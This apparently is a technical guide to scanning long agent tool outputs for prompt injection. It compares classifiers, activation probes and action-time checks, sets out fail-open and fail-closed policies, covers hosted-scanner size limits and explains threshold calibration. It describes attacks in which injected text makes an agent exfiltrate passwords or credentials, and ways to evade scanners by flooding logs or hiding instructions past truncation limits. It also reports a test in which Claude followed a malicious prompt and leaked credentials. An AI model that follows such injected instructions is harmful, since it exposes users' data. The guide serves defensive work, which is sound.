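Zhang and colleagues designed BrowseSafe for browsers with built-in agents. Its first component is a list of tools that can return text written by outsiders, such as tools that fetch web pages or read emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Every call to a listed tool triggers a scan. Tools that only do calculations are generally exempt.

The software then removes any fields that a language model wrote, such as summaries, and scans the raw content. Zhang and colleagues reason that an injected instruction may already have influenced a summary, or the summary may omit the suspicious part. If the agent also reads the summary, scanning the summary too makes sense.

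Next, the software splits any content above a fixed token limit into chunks that don't overlap, and separate model calls score the chunks in parallel. If any chunk is flagged, the whole document is flagged. A builder who copies this design should add some overlap between chunks.

The scan runs while the agent's model plans its next step, so it adds little delay. But the model may have already read an injected instruction, so the software has to hold back the planned action until the scan returns a result.

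The classifier is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 11,039 pages from their benchmark. When they had earlier trained models without harmless pages that resembled attacks, the models memorised the vocabulary of the attacks and did badly on realistic attacks.

They propose sending text with borderline scores to a slower reasoning model, because frontier models performed better on some kinds of unfamiliar text. The reasoning model's verdicts could also supply new training examples. They didn't measure this second stage, so the published results are for the fine-tuned classifier alone.

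| Model | F1 | Injected pages caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 84.1% | Under 1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning budget | 0.863 | 80.1% | 23–36 s across settings |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.855 | 79.2% | About 2 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.360 | 22.1% | 0.19 s on a CPU |

BrowseSafe was the fastest of the accurate models, but it had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues expect most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 test pages at this setting, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. The commercial models date from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

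Zhang and colleagues say they chose a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, but BrowseSafe's detection rate and balanced accuracy of 91.2% imply that it flagged nearly 2% of harmless test pages. The models also read each page whole, up to 80,000 tokens, so the F1 score doesn't include any errors from splitting pages into chunks. BrowseSafe may do worse on other attacks. Underhill (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that researchers at Lasso later found it passed about 36% of their malicious prompts as safe.

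### Probes on the agent's own activations

The agent's model has to read the log anyway. As it does so, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state or activation. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

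z = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant. A standard function then converts z into a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no computation compared with reading the log a second time.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each probe reads the hidden state just before the model starts its reply and predicts whether the latest tool output contained an injection. They trained the probes on AgentDojo runs and tested them on attacks, system prompts and applications absent from the training data.

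The probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen injected case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. These values are slightly optimistic, because Dong and colleagues reported results from the layer that did best on the test data. They also limited the context to 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the backup log.

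A probe can also get a high AUROC from the wrong cues. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step of the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without reading any text or hidden states. AgentDojo's injections come at predictable moments and make outputs longer, so a probe can score well without recognising an injection.

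To expose this, they compared each attack with two harmless cases. One was the same moment in a run without the injection, and the other contained a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second in familiar applications. After they added such cases to the training data and switched to a different linear classifier, the rates fell to 17% and 11%.

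They then estimated the cost of a cascade with a probe as its first stage. The table gives medians over six open models for a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain an attack. Each cell shows the number of outputs sent to a second check, then the share of successful attacks that the probe flags. A successful attack is one that the agent carried out when nothing stopped it.

| Application and threshold | Standard probe | Probe with the added training data |
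|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default threshold of 0.5 | 315,000 / 100% | 74,000 / 99% |
| Familiar, threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 20,000 / 79% | 21,000 / 95% |
| New, default threshold | 290,000 / 100% | 41,000 / 88% |
| New, threshold from the training applications | 60,000 / 80% | 37,000 / 82% |
| New, threshold that flags 1% of the new application's own normal outputs | 23,000 / 87% | 21,000 / 74% |

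At one second per check, 315,000 checks take 88 hours and 74,000 take 21 hours. Most of the improvement from 79% to 95% came from changing the classifier, since the new one reached 91% with the original training data. The new training data mainly reduced false alarms. In new applications, the standard probe caught more attacks than the improved probe when its threshold was set using the application's own traffic, so the improved probe isn't necessarily better everywhere.

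A simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output did about as well as the improved probe in the training applications. With a threshold set on those applications, the filter flagged a median of 100% of successful attacks in them but only 38% in new applications, where the improved probe flagged 82%. AgentDojo reuses a few attack templates, which makes word counts unusually effective.

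For the backup log, the cost of a probe depends on how often it triggers a second check. If Claude Opus 5.5 has to judge the whole log each time, a probe that flags 7.4% of logs adds an average of 6 cents per log, and one that flags 31.5% adds 27 cents. A probe on the last hidden state gives one score for the whole log, so it doesn't show where the instruction is. The scanner can run a windowed classifier on the flagged logs to find the most suspicious passages, then send only those to the judge.

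### Probes on long inputs

The best evidence on probes and long texts comes from a different task, detecting users' requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost over ten times as much.

The problem was partly how the probes combined information from different tokens. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, as it does with window scores. Probes that learned how much weight to give each token raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest score instead. One of their designs computes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and keeps the maximum. Since that maximum comes from a specific run, this kind of probe could also help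 locate an injection.

Researchers combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Flash. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either model alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper setting cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and was still more accurate than Flash. An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), had used the same arrangement to find high-stakes conversations. Neither result shows how well such a cascade would find one injected paragraph in a 200,000-token log.

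*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to focus the model on the classification question before the probe reads its hidden state. The software copies the model's cache of already processed text and adds a short instruction to classify the input. The probe reads the resulting hidden state, and the software discards the copy. The model processes only the added instruction, so this takes little extra compute even after a very long log.

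All of these probes need the model's internal states, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out, and companies that rent out closed models don't normally provide them. A builder can instead run the probe on a small open model that reads the same text. Dong and colleagues applied a probe on Qwen3-8B to transcripts from other models, and it did about as well as those models' own probes. But this requires processing the whole context a second time, which removes the main saving.

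### Checking before a risky action

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks for injections later, when the agent is about to do something risky, so the detector can take the proposed action into account. The builder lists the actions that trigger a check, such as running shell commands or using credentials. Routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without one.

Suppose the agent has read the backup log and now proposes to send the password file to an outside address. The software holds the action and carries out these steps:

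1. An open model reads the user's request, all the text from tools and the proposed action in one pass.
2. For each token of tool text, the software calculates how much attention the action's tokens paid to it, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on one token when it processes another.
3. It finds the run of 10 tokens with the highest average attention and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before and the 50 after.
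4. It repeats step 3 until it has three passages that don't overlap, or 630 tokens in total.
5. A judge reads these passages, a short summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It gives a brief reason and answers No, or Yes with the injected text.

The extra tokens in step 3 make it more likely that a passage includes the whole instruction. A 120-token instruction fits easily if the attention peak is near its end, but the passage may miss part of it if the peak is near its start.

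By default, Llama 3.1 8B supplies the attention weights and a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is the judge. The agent can be a closed model. In tests on AgentDojo with seven agents, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, at most 1% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% or less, and task completion fell from 73% to 71%.

Wang and colleagues also tested six sets of longer texts, including reports, news and code. No more than 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with up to 89% without a defence. The judge seems to account for most of this improvement, since it did nearly as well on most of these tests when given the full text instead of the selected passages. Selecting passages mainly shortens the judge's input.

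Each check averaged 8.2 seconds on an A100 with AgentDojo's short contexts, so the method checks only risky actions. The backup log would take longer and wouldn't fit into Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts about 128,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the search to the most recent tool outputs, but that doesn't help when a single output is too long. The builder would need an open model with a longer context.

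The check can't stop harm that doesn't involve a listed action. If an injected instruction makes the agent report the wrong cause for the backup failure, the check won't run unless the builder also lists the final answer as an action. The judge can also be wrong about text it reads. On AgentDyn, another benchmark of agent tasks, it flagged an email in which an acquaintance asked the user to buy a light bulb and gave a password for the payment. The email was harmless in that test, but the same words from a stranger could well be an attack.

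Attacks that targeted the judge as well as the agent succeeded slightly more often. In tests on code completion, automated attacks optimised against both succeeded 6% to 8% of the time, and the best of four hand-written attacks succeeded 9% of the time.

### Choosing between the three

| | Cascade | Activation probe | AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text covered | The classifier scores every window, and the judge reads a few percent | Everything the agent's model reads | The open model reads all the tool text, and the judge reads about 630 tokens of it |
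| Added cost for the log | About $0.09 with Opus 5.5 as judge and q = 5% | Almost none, plus a second check for flagged logs | One more reading by an open model and a short judge call for each risky action |
| Added delay | Up to 47 s for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on one GPU, plus a few seconds for the judge | Almost none unless the log needs a second check | 8.2 s per check on short contexts, more for the log |
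| Access required | The tool output | The hidden states of the agent's model, or of an open model that rereads the text | The full context, the proposed action and an open model's attention weights |
| Main way of failing | The classifier gives an injected instruction a low score | The probe has learned cues that don't carry over to new applications | The harm comes from an action that isn't on the list |

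A builder who hosts the agent's model should try a probe first, since it covers the whole log with almost no extra compute, and use a judge to confirm what the probe flags. With a rented model, a cascade is the practical way to scan text before the agent reads it. AgentWatcher works with either and can catch some of the instructions that the first check missed, if the software can hold back the agent's actions while AgentWatcher runs.

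## What to do with flagged text and text that was not scanned

A detector only produces scores, so the builder has to decide what the software does with them. Some hosted scanners leave this entirely to the customer. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes AWS's scanner for agents, released in June 2026, as detect-only. It returns scores, and the customer's software blocks, edits or passes the text. The builder also needs a rule for text that no detector scored.

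### When a window scores high

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole output | The agent never reads the instruction | The agent loses all 200,000 tokens of the log |
| Remove the window | The instruction is gone, if the window held all of it | The agent loses about 512 tokens, possibly the ones it needed |
| Pass the text with a warning | The agent reads the instruction and may still follow it | The agent may distrust a genuine repair command |
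| Stop and ask the user | The user decides | The user loses time and pays less attention to the next question |

Dropping the whole output is the simplest rule, but the agent loses more as outputs get longer, because one harmless line flagged by mistake can remove an entire log. Even on short outputs, Qwen3 completed fewer than half as many tasks in Yu and colleagues' tests with a classifier that did this.

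Removing one window loses only 0.26% of the log, but the lost text may be what the agent is looking for. The harmless text most likely to score high contains commands, such as an error message with a suggested fix. To lose less, the software can score the window's 13 or so lines one by one, remove those that score high and score the rest of the window again. If no single line scores high, it should remove the whole window. It should also remove the rest of any record that the window cuts in two, since a long instruction may continue there. A fixed notice in the gap lets the agent know that the log is incomplete.

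If flagged text is passed to the agent with a warning, safety depends on whether the agent's model resists the injected instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. That may be good enough for an agent that only reads files, but not for one that makes payments.

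Asking the user works only if the questions are rare. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. It is also better to ask about an action than about a piece of text, because most people will know whether they wanted to send a password file to an outside address, but few can tell whether a log line is an injection. For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, Anthropic runs classifiers that steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before it acts.

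The response can also depend on the score. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* suggests blocking high-confidence threats, sending ambiguous ones to a person and logging the rest.

### When the budget runs out

If the scanner runs out of budget after scoring 40 of the log's 391 windows, the builder has four options for the other 351.

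**The software can withhold unscanned text until the agent requests it.** It gives the agent the scanned windows and keeps the rest in a file. When the agent requests another part, the detector scores that part first. The agent never reads unscanned text, but each request adds a short delay.

**Delivering only the scanned windows** uses fewer resources, but the agent can't go back for the rest. Because the agent never reads a skipped window, the scanner can select the text most useful for the task instead of sampling at random. Forty random windows have a 10% chance of including the line that explains the failure. A text search for errors around the time of the backup should be much more likely to find it.

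**The system can deliver all the text but suspend consequential actions** until the scan is complete. The agent can then read the whole log and look for the cause, but it can't send messages or change files. This suits tasks that end in a report to the user, although an injected instruction could still make the report wrong.

**Delivering everything unmarked** would let 93% of injected instructions reach the agent at a detection rate of 0.7, and the user would believe that the log had passed a scan. Detectors that truncate their input have the same effect, though nobody chose it. Marking the unscanned part is better and adds almost no overhead, but it is only a warning.

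### Failing open and failing closed

A scanner may be unable to finish because of its budget, a time-out or an outage. It fails open if the text or action goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if the software blocks it. Products differ in their defaults. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that Google's Vertex AI platform can continue when its scanner is unavailable, so a normal reply doesn't prove that a scan took place. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, AISIX, a gateway that can send requests through Microsoft's scanner, blocks them by default if the scanner fails or times out.

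A single setting for the whole agent is too crude because some actions can do much more harm than others. Blocking a search of the company's manuals wastes time and prevents little harm, but a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover.

| Action while the scan is incomplete | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the company's own manuals | Fail open | Nothing leaves the company, and the detector can scan the results |
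| Read another local file | Fail open, except for passwords and keys | Private text in the context is something that a later action could leak |
| Fetch a web address that the agent composed | Fail closed | The address itself can carry private data to an outsider |
| Write to the agent's long-term memory | Fail closed | Later sessions would load the injected text again |
| Change files on the server | Fail closed, unless the software can undo the change | The damage may be permanent |
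| Send an email or a payment | Fail closed, then ask the user | Nobody can reliably take it back |

Checking only the destination of an action is not enough. Anthropic describes a case in which a malicious file in a user's workspace led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to reach. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

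Failing closed lets anyone who can make an output longer block the task. If each request to the server adds a 40-token line to the log, 5,000 requests double its length, and none of those lines has to look like an attack. If the scanner rejects any log it can't finish, the agent can't diagnose the failed backup. A single line that quotes a well-known injection also blocks the task if the scanner drops the whole output after one flag.

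Failing open on long outputs is worse, because the person who inflated the log can also put an instruction in the part that goes unscanned. A low average rate of injections does not justify failing open, because an attacker who can overload the scanner will do so when they have an instruction to hide.

A builder can make this kind of blocking harder by limiting how many lines from any one sender reach the agent and replacing the rest with a count. It also helps to reserve part of the scan budget for the server's own messages, and to block the agent's actions when a scan is incomplete while still letting it read the text that was scanned.

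### Scanning while the agent works

The user doesn't always have to wait for the scan. The software can run it alongside the agent and hold back the first consequential action:

1. The software saves a copy of the agent's context and working files.
2. It gives the log to the agent and starts the scan.
3. The agent carries out actions from a list of harmless ones, such as reading local files.
4. When the agent proposes anything else, the software holds the action until the detector has scored every tool output in the context.
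5. If nothing scores high, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software restores the saved copy, removes the flagged text and lets the agent start again from there.

The user waits only if the agent reaches step 4 before the scan ends. Suppose the scan takes 47 seconds, as with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. If the agent reads files for 30 seconds before it proposes a change, the user waits 17 seconds for the scan. If the agent reads for a minute, the user doesn't have to wait for the scan.

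This is safe only if none of the actions in step 3 can send data out or cause lasting changes. The restore in step 5 is necessary because the agent may already have copied the instruction into its notes or plan, where deleting the flagged window from the context would not remove it. Starting again with Claude Opus 5.5 can cost another $0.80 for reading the log, so this arrangement works best when flags are rare. The agent's final answer should wait for the scan, since the user may act on it.

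AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends a similar checkpoint for code that a model writes. By default, Amazon's scanner checks generated text every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function takes 100 checks. In AWS's example, 15 developers working at once exceeded their limits within minutes. AWS advises checking the finished code just before the software saves it, and treats everything before that as a draft. Some of an agent's intermediate steps call tools, so they can't all count as drafts.

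Anthropic favours inspecting tool outputs live. In Claude Code and its desktop product Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can run a classifier on the returned text before it enters the context. The classifier can be a small, fast model. Anthropic wants results from network-connected tools to get the same scrutiny as web pages, since even a connector that the company has audited can fetch a file containing an injection. It accepts the added delay because an attack is hard to find afterwards. If an injected instruction makes the agent leak data, the records contain only a successful, authorised request.

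Anthropic also says that the classifiers will miss some attacks. In an internal test, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, and Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Scanning tool outputs can't catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on network and file access would have stopped it, so the gate in step 4 shouldn't be the only restriction on what the agent can send.

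### Size limits of hosted scanners

At four characters per token, the backup log has about 800,000 characters, far more than the main hosted scanners accept for one injection check.

| Scanner | Limit for injection checks | What happens above the limit | Requests for the log, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters across up to five documents | The request fails with an error | 80 |
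| Google Model Armor | 10,000 tokens | The filter reports a match if it finds one, and otherwise reports that it skipped the text | About 20 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, ApplyGuardrail | A quota of characters per second, originally about 25,000 | The service rejects the request as too much traffic | 32 at 25,000 characters each |

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives the limit, and its *Prompt Shields* confirms the error. An error is inconvenient but hard to mistake for a clean result, unless the builder's code ignores it. Some gateways split the text automatically. TrueFoundry, for example, sends at most 9,500 characters per request to allow for differences in how it and Azure count characters.

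Model Armor is easier to misread because code that checks only for MATCH_FOUND will treat a skipped log as clean. Google Cloud lists three possible results: MATCH_FOUND, NO_MATCH_FOUND and EXECUTION_SKIPPED. It introduced the explicit skip result and a higher token limit on July 28, 2025, according to its *Model Armor release notes*. Before then, the limit was 2,000 tokens, and Google Cloud warned that longer text would reduce accuracy without causing an error. Model Armor also skips any input over 4 MB, but it has no token limit when it scans text as a real-time stream.

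Amazon measures text in units of 1,000 characters. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* gives a default limit of 25 units per second and recommends splitting longer text into pieces, starting with 12 units each. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports a higher limit of 200 units per second for content filters. At that rate, scanning the log takes four seconds. However, LiteLLM (2026), a gateway project, added automatic splitting because requests above 25,000 characters still failed, so a builder should check the quota on their own account. For the newer detect-only service, AWS's *Quotas* gives a limit of 1,500 requests per minute but no limit on text length.

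Bedrock can also leave text of any size unscanned if it isn't tagged. When a builder attaches the scanner to an InvokeModel call, it checks for prompt attacks only in text the builder has tagged as user input, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so an untagged tool output reaches the model without this check. The service can report how many characters it checked and the total, as AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes, and a builder can compare the two to catch such gaps.

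### Partial inspection in web firewalls

Web application firewalls, which check requests to websites for attacks, have had this problem for much longer. Amazon's firewall inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services. For others, it inspects the first 16 KB by default and up to 64 KB if the operator raises the limit. If the firewall allows the request, the website receives all of it, including the part the firewall didn't inspect.

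AWS therefore has operators choose a rule for oversized requests. "Continue" inspects the part within the limit, "Match" treats the request as if it had triggered the rule, and "No match" treats it as if it hadn't. The web console requires a choice, but elsewhere the default is "Continue", which amounts to truncation. AWS advises operators to block oversized requests except for the specific kinds they need to allow.

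ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, rejects oversized requests by default. Its alternative setting, ProcessPartial, inspects the text up to the limit and ignores the rest. ModSecurity's *Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean* (2026) demonstrates this with several uploaded files, one of which contains a forbidden word. A rule that searched for the word detected it when that file came first and missed it when the file came after the limit. The developers added ProcessPartial for operators who want to observe traffic without blocking it.

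Firewall operators can usually reject oversized requests, because few legitimate forms are megabytes long. But long logs are normal tool outputs, so an agent's builder needs an option between rejecting them and letting the agent read them unchecked.

### A policy for the backup log

This table is for an agent whose only task is to find out why the backup failed. Sending files to outside addresses is blocked in every row. The score limits are placeholders until the builder has tested the detector and measured how often it blocks harmless tasks (see "Setting thresholds and testing the scanner").

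| Situation | What the agent receives | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The scan is complete and no window scores above 0.5 | The whole log | Read local files and report; ask the user before changing anything |
| A few windows score above 0.9 | The log without the affected records, with a notice in each gap | Read local files and report, with a mention of the removed records |
| A few windows score between 0.5 and 0.9 | The whole log, with a warning beside the affected lines | Read local files and report; make no changes |
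| More than 5% of windows score above 0.5 | Nothing until the user has looked at some of them | Wait, because the detector may be unsuited to this log or someone may be flooding it |
| The budget runs out | Scanned windows around the errors, and others on request once the detector has scored them | Read local files and report; make no changes |
| The scanner is down or times out | Nothing from the log | Read files that outsiders can't write to, and tell the user that the scan failed |
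| The log is several times its usual length | A limited number of lines per sender, after a scan | Read local files and report; the software alerts the administrator |

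## Setting thresholds and testing the scanner

A detector that wrongly flags only one harmless window in a thousand will still flag about a third of harmless logs. Let f be the share of harmless windows that the detector flags, and suppose that its mistakes on different windows are independent. It then passes all n windows of a harmless output with probability (1 − f)^n. The scanner flags the output if any window scores above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is

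1 − (1 − f)^n.

To hold the rate per output at some value a, the detector needs a rate per window of

f = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n).

| Output | Windows | Harmless outputs flagged at f = 1% | At f = 0.1% | f that holds the output's rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.20% |
| Documentation page | 49 | 39% | 4.8% | 0.021% |
| Research paper | 245 | 91% | 22% | 0.0041% |
| Backup log | 391 | 98% | 32% | 0.0026% |

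For the log, 0.0026% allows one false alarm in about 39,000 harmless windows.

Better coverage therefore brings more false alarms. At f = 0.1%, a scanner that reads 40 of the log's windows flags 4% of harmless logs, and one that reads all 391 flags 32%. The builder can raise the scanner's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more injections. When Liu and colleagues scored LongPIBench's documents in smaller segments, the detectors missed fewer injections but raised far more false alarms.

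Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per output is high, because injections are rare. Suppose one output in a thousand contains an injection and the scanner catches 70% of them. For every thousand outputs, it raises about ten false alarms and 0.7 correct ones, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar figure for its own trained detector. When one text in ten contained an injection, 89% of the detector's flags were correct, but when one in a thousand did, only 7% were.

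### Windows from the same output are alike

The formula assumes the detector's mistakes are independent, but windows from one log share their format and vocabulary, and overlapping windows also share text. A harmless phrase that triggers the detector may appear in hundreds of windows of one server's logs and in no other logs. In the extreme case, the 1% of windows that the detector flags all come from the same 1% of logs, and the scanner flags 1% of logs instead of 98%. Real rates usually fall between these two values. The rate per output can't exceed n × f, however the mistakes cluster.

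Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect of text length with a small detector that scores windows of 15 words, with a new window starting every 5 words. They ran it on 500 harmless pieces of email text at each length, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The last column shows the formula's results with f = 3.25%, the value that fits the shortest texts.

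| Length in words | Windows | Harmless texts flagged | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The false alarm rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts, roughly as if each text had 60% as many windows, but it still reached 100%. The detector ranked texts about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.998 at 2,000 words, so the problem was the fixed threshold.

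### Setting the threshold on whole outputs

Nobody knows in advance how similar a log's windows will be, so the builder should measure false alarms on complete outputs. Estimating the per-window rate f first would not save work, because at one false alarm per 39,000 windows, the builder would need about 100 harmless logs to expect one false alarm.

The method is to scan a set of harmless outputs of similar length, keep the highest window score of each, and choose a threshold that about 1% of them exceed. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, do this for detectors of AI-generated text, with a separate threshold for each length. For a new text with score s and m harmless texts in the same length group, they compute

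p = (1 + number of harmless texts that score s or higher) / (m + 1)

and flag the text if p is at most the chosen rate. If the new text comes from the same source as the harmless set, this keeps the average false-positive rate at or below the chosen rate. It needs no assumption about the shape of the scores or about how windows within a text are related. In Python:

```
def threshold(top_scores, rate=0.01):
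    s = sorted(top_scores, reverse=True)
    k = int(rate * (len(s) + 1))
    return s[k - 1] if k > 0 else float("inf")
```

The scanner flags an output whose highest window score is above the returned value. With 1,000 harmless logs, that value is the tenth-highest score. With fewer than 99 logs, the function returns infinity because a set that small can't support a 1% rate.

The guarantee holds on average across many calibration sets, so the actual rate can exceed the target with any one set. In Janga and Zhan's simulation with 1,000 texts per length and a target of 1%, the actual rate usually fell between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Scanning 1,000 logs, each split into 509 overlapping windows, costs about $10 at Groq's price for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, or takes 13 hours on one A100.

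Janga and Zhan also tested detectors with a single threshold for all lengths, set to flag 5% of human-written texts at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, one detector flagged 29% of human-written texts and another flagged 1%. Length can therefore shift the rate in either direction, depending on how the detector computes its score. Broad length groups caused a milder version of the same problem, as did mixing sources. At 50 tokens, a threshold set on a mixture of three sources flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news items. An agent's builder should likewise set a threshold for each length group within each tool. If a tool returns few long outputs, it's safer to use the threshold of the next longer group than that of a shorter one.

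Some detectors can't reach a 1% rate at any threshold because too many of their scores are equal. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran into this with judges that stated their confidence in a few coarse steps. If the provider reveals the probabilities of Yes and No, computing the score from them, as described near the start, gives finer values.

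The builder should set the threshold on one set of outputs, then run the final test on another. *SearchInject* (2026) screens web pages before a language model reads them. Its threshold of 0.973853 caught the most planted pages in the calibration data while flagging no more than 0.5% of clean ones. The researchers then kept the threshold fixed, and they warn that the 0.5% limit may not hold on new pages.

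Choosing a threshold only to avoid misses can make a scanner useless. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) set a GPT-5.5 judge's threshold so that it missed nothing in the calibration data. At that threshold, the judge flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in the same data.

### Fifteen detectors and two judges on the same tests

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detectors that ranked texts well overall but caught few attacks when false alarms had to be rare. Similarly, Lan and colleagues' judge had an AUROC of 0.897 on their mixed test set but caught only 8.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

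*PromptShield* (2025) argued early on for testing at low false-positive rates. Meta had reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but on PromptShield's data it caught 12.8%.

Liu applied this standard to fifteen detectors and two judges, using text that an agent would receive from its tools. AgentDojo and τ-bench both list the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any planted attacks, which produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. He then planted published attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled any output that differed from its clean version as injected.

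In his first attempt, he had searched each output for the attack's exact words. AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats an output, so the search missed the attack in every output containing one of the attack templates and labelled those outputs harmless.

The table also includes results on BIPIA. It shows false alarms at each detector's default threshold, and detection at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts in the same test. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

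| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 17.5% / 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
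| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% / 1.8% | 10.3% / 3.4% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% / 93.1% | 97.9% / 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% / 0.5% | 7.2% / 1.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% / 4.4% | 28.9% / 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
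| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% / 4.8% | 53.6% / 9.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Protect AI v2-small | 12.1% / 1.4% | 34.0% / 2.8% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v1 | 3.5% / 5.1% | 12.4% / 6.8% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Not reported / 4.4% | Not reported / 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
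| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Not reported / 5.4% | Not reported / 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

False alarms add up over the outputs in a task, as they do over windows. An AgentDojo task has 3.5 outputs on average, so PIGuard's false alarm rate rises from 29.5% per output to 59.8% per task. One output it wrongly flagged, with a score of 1.00, confirmed that a password had been updated.

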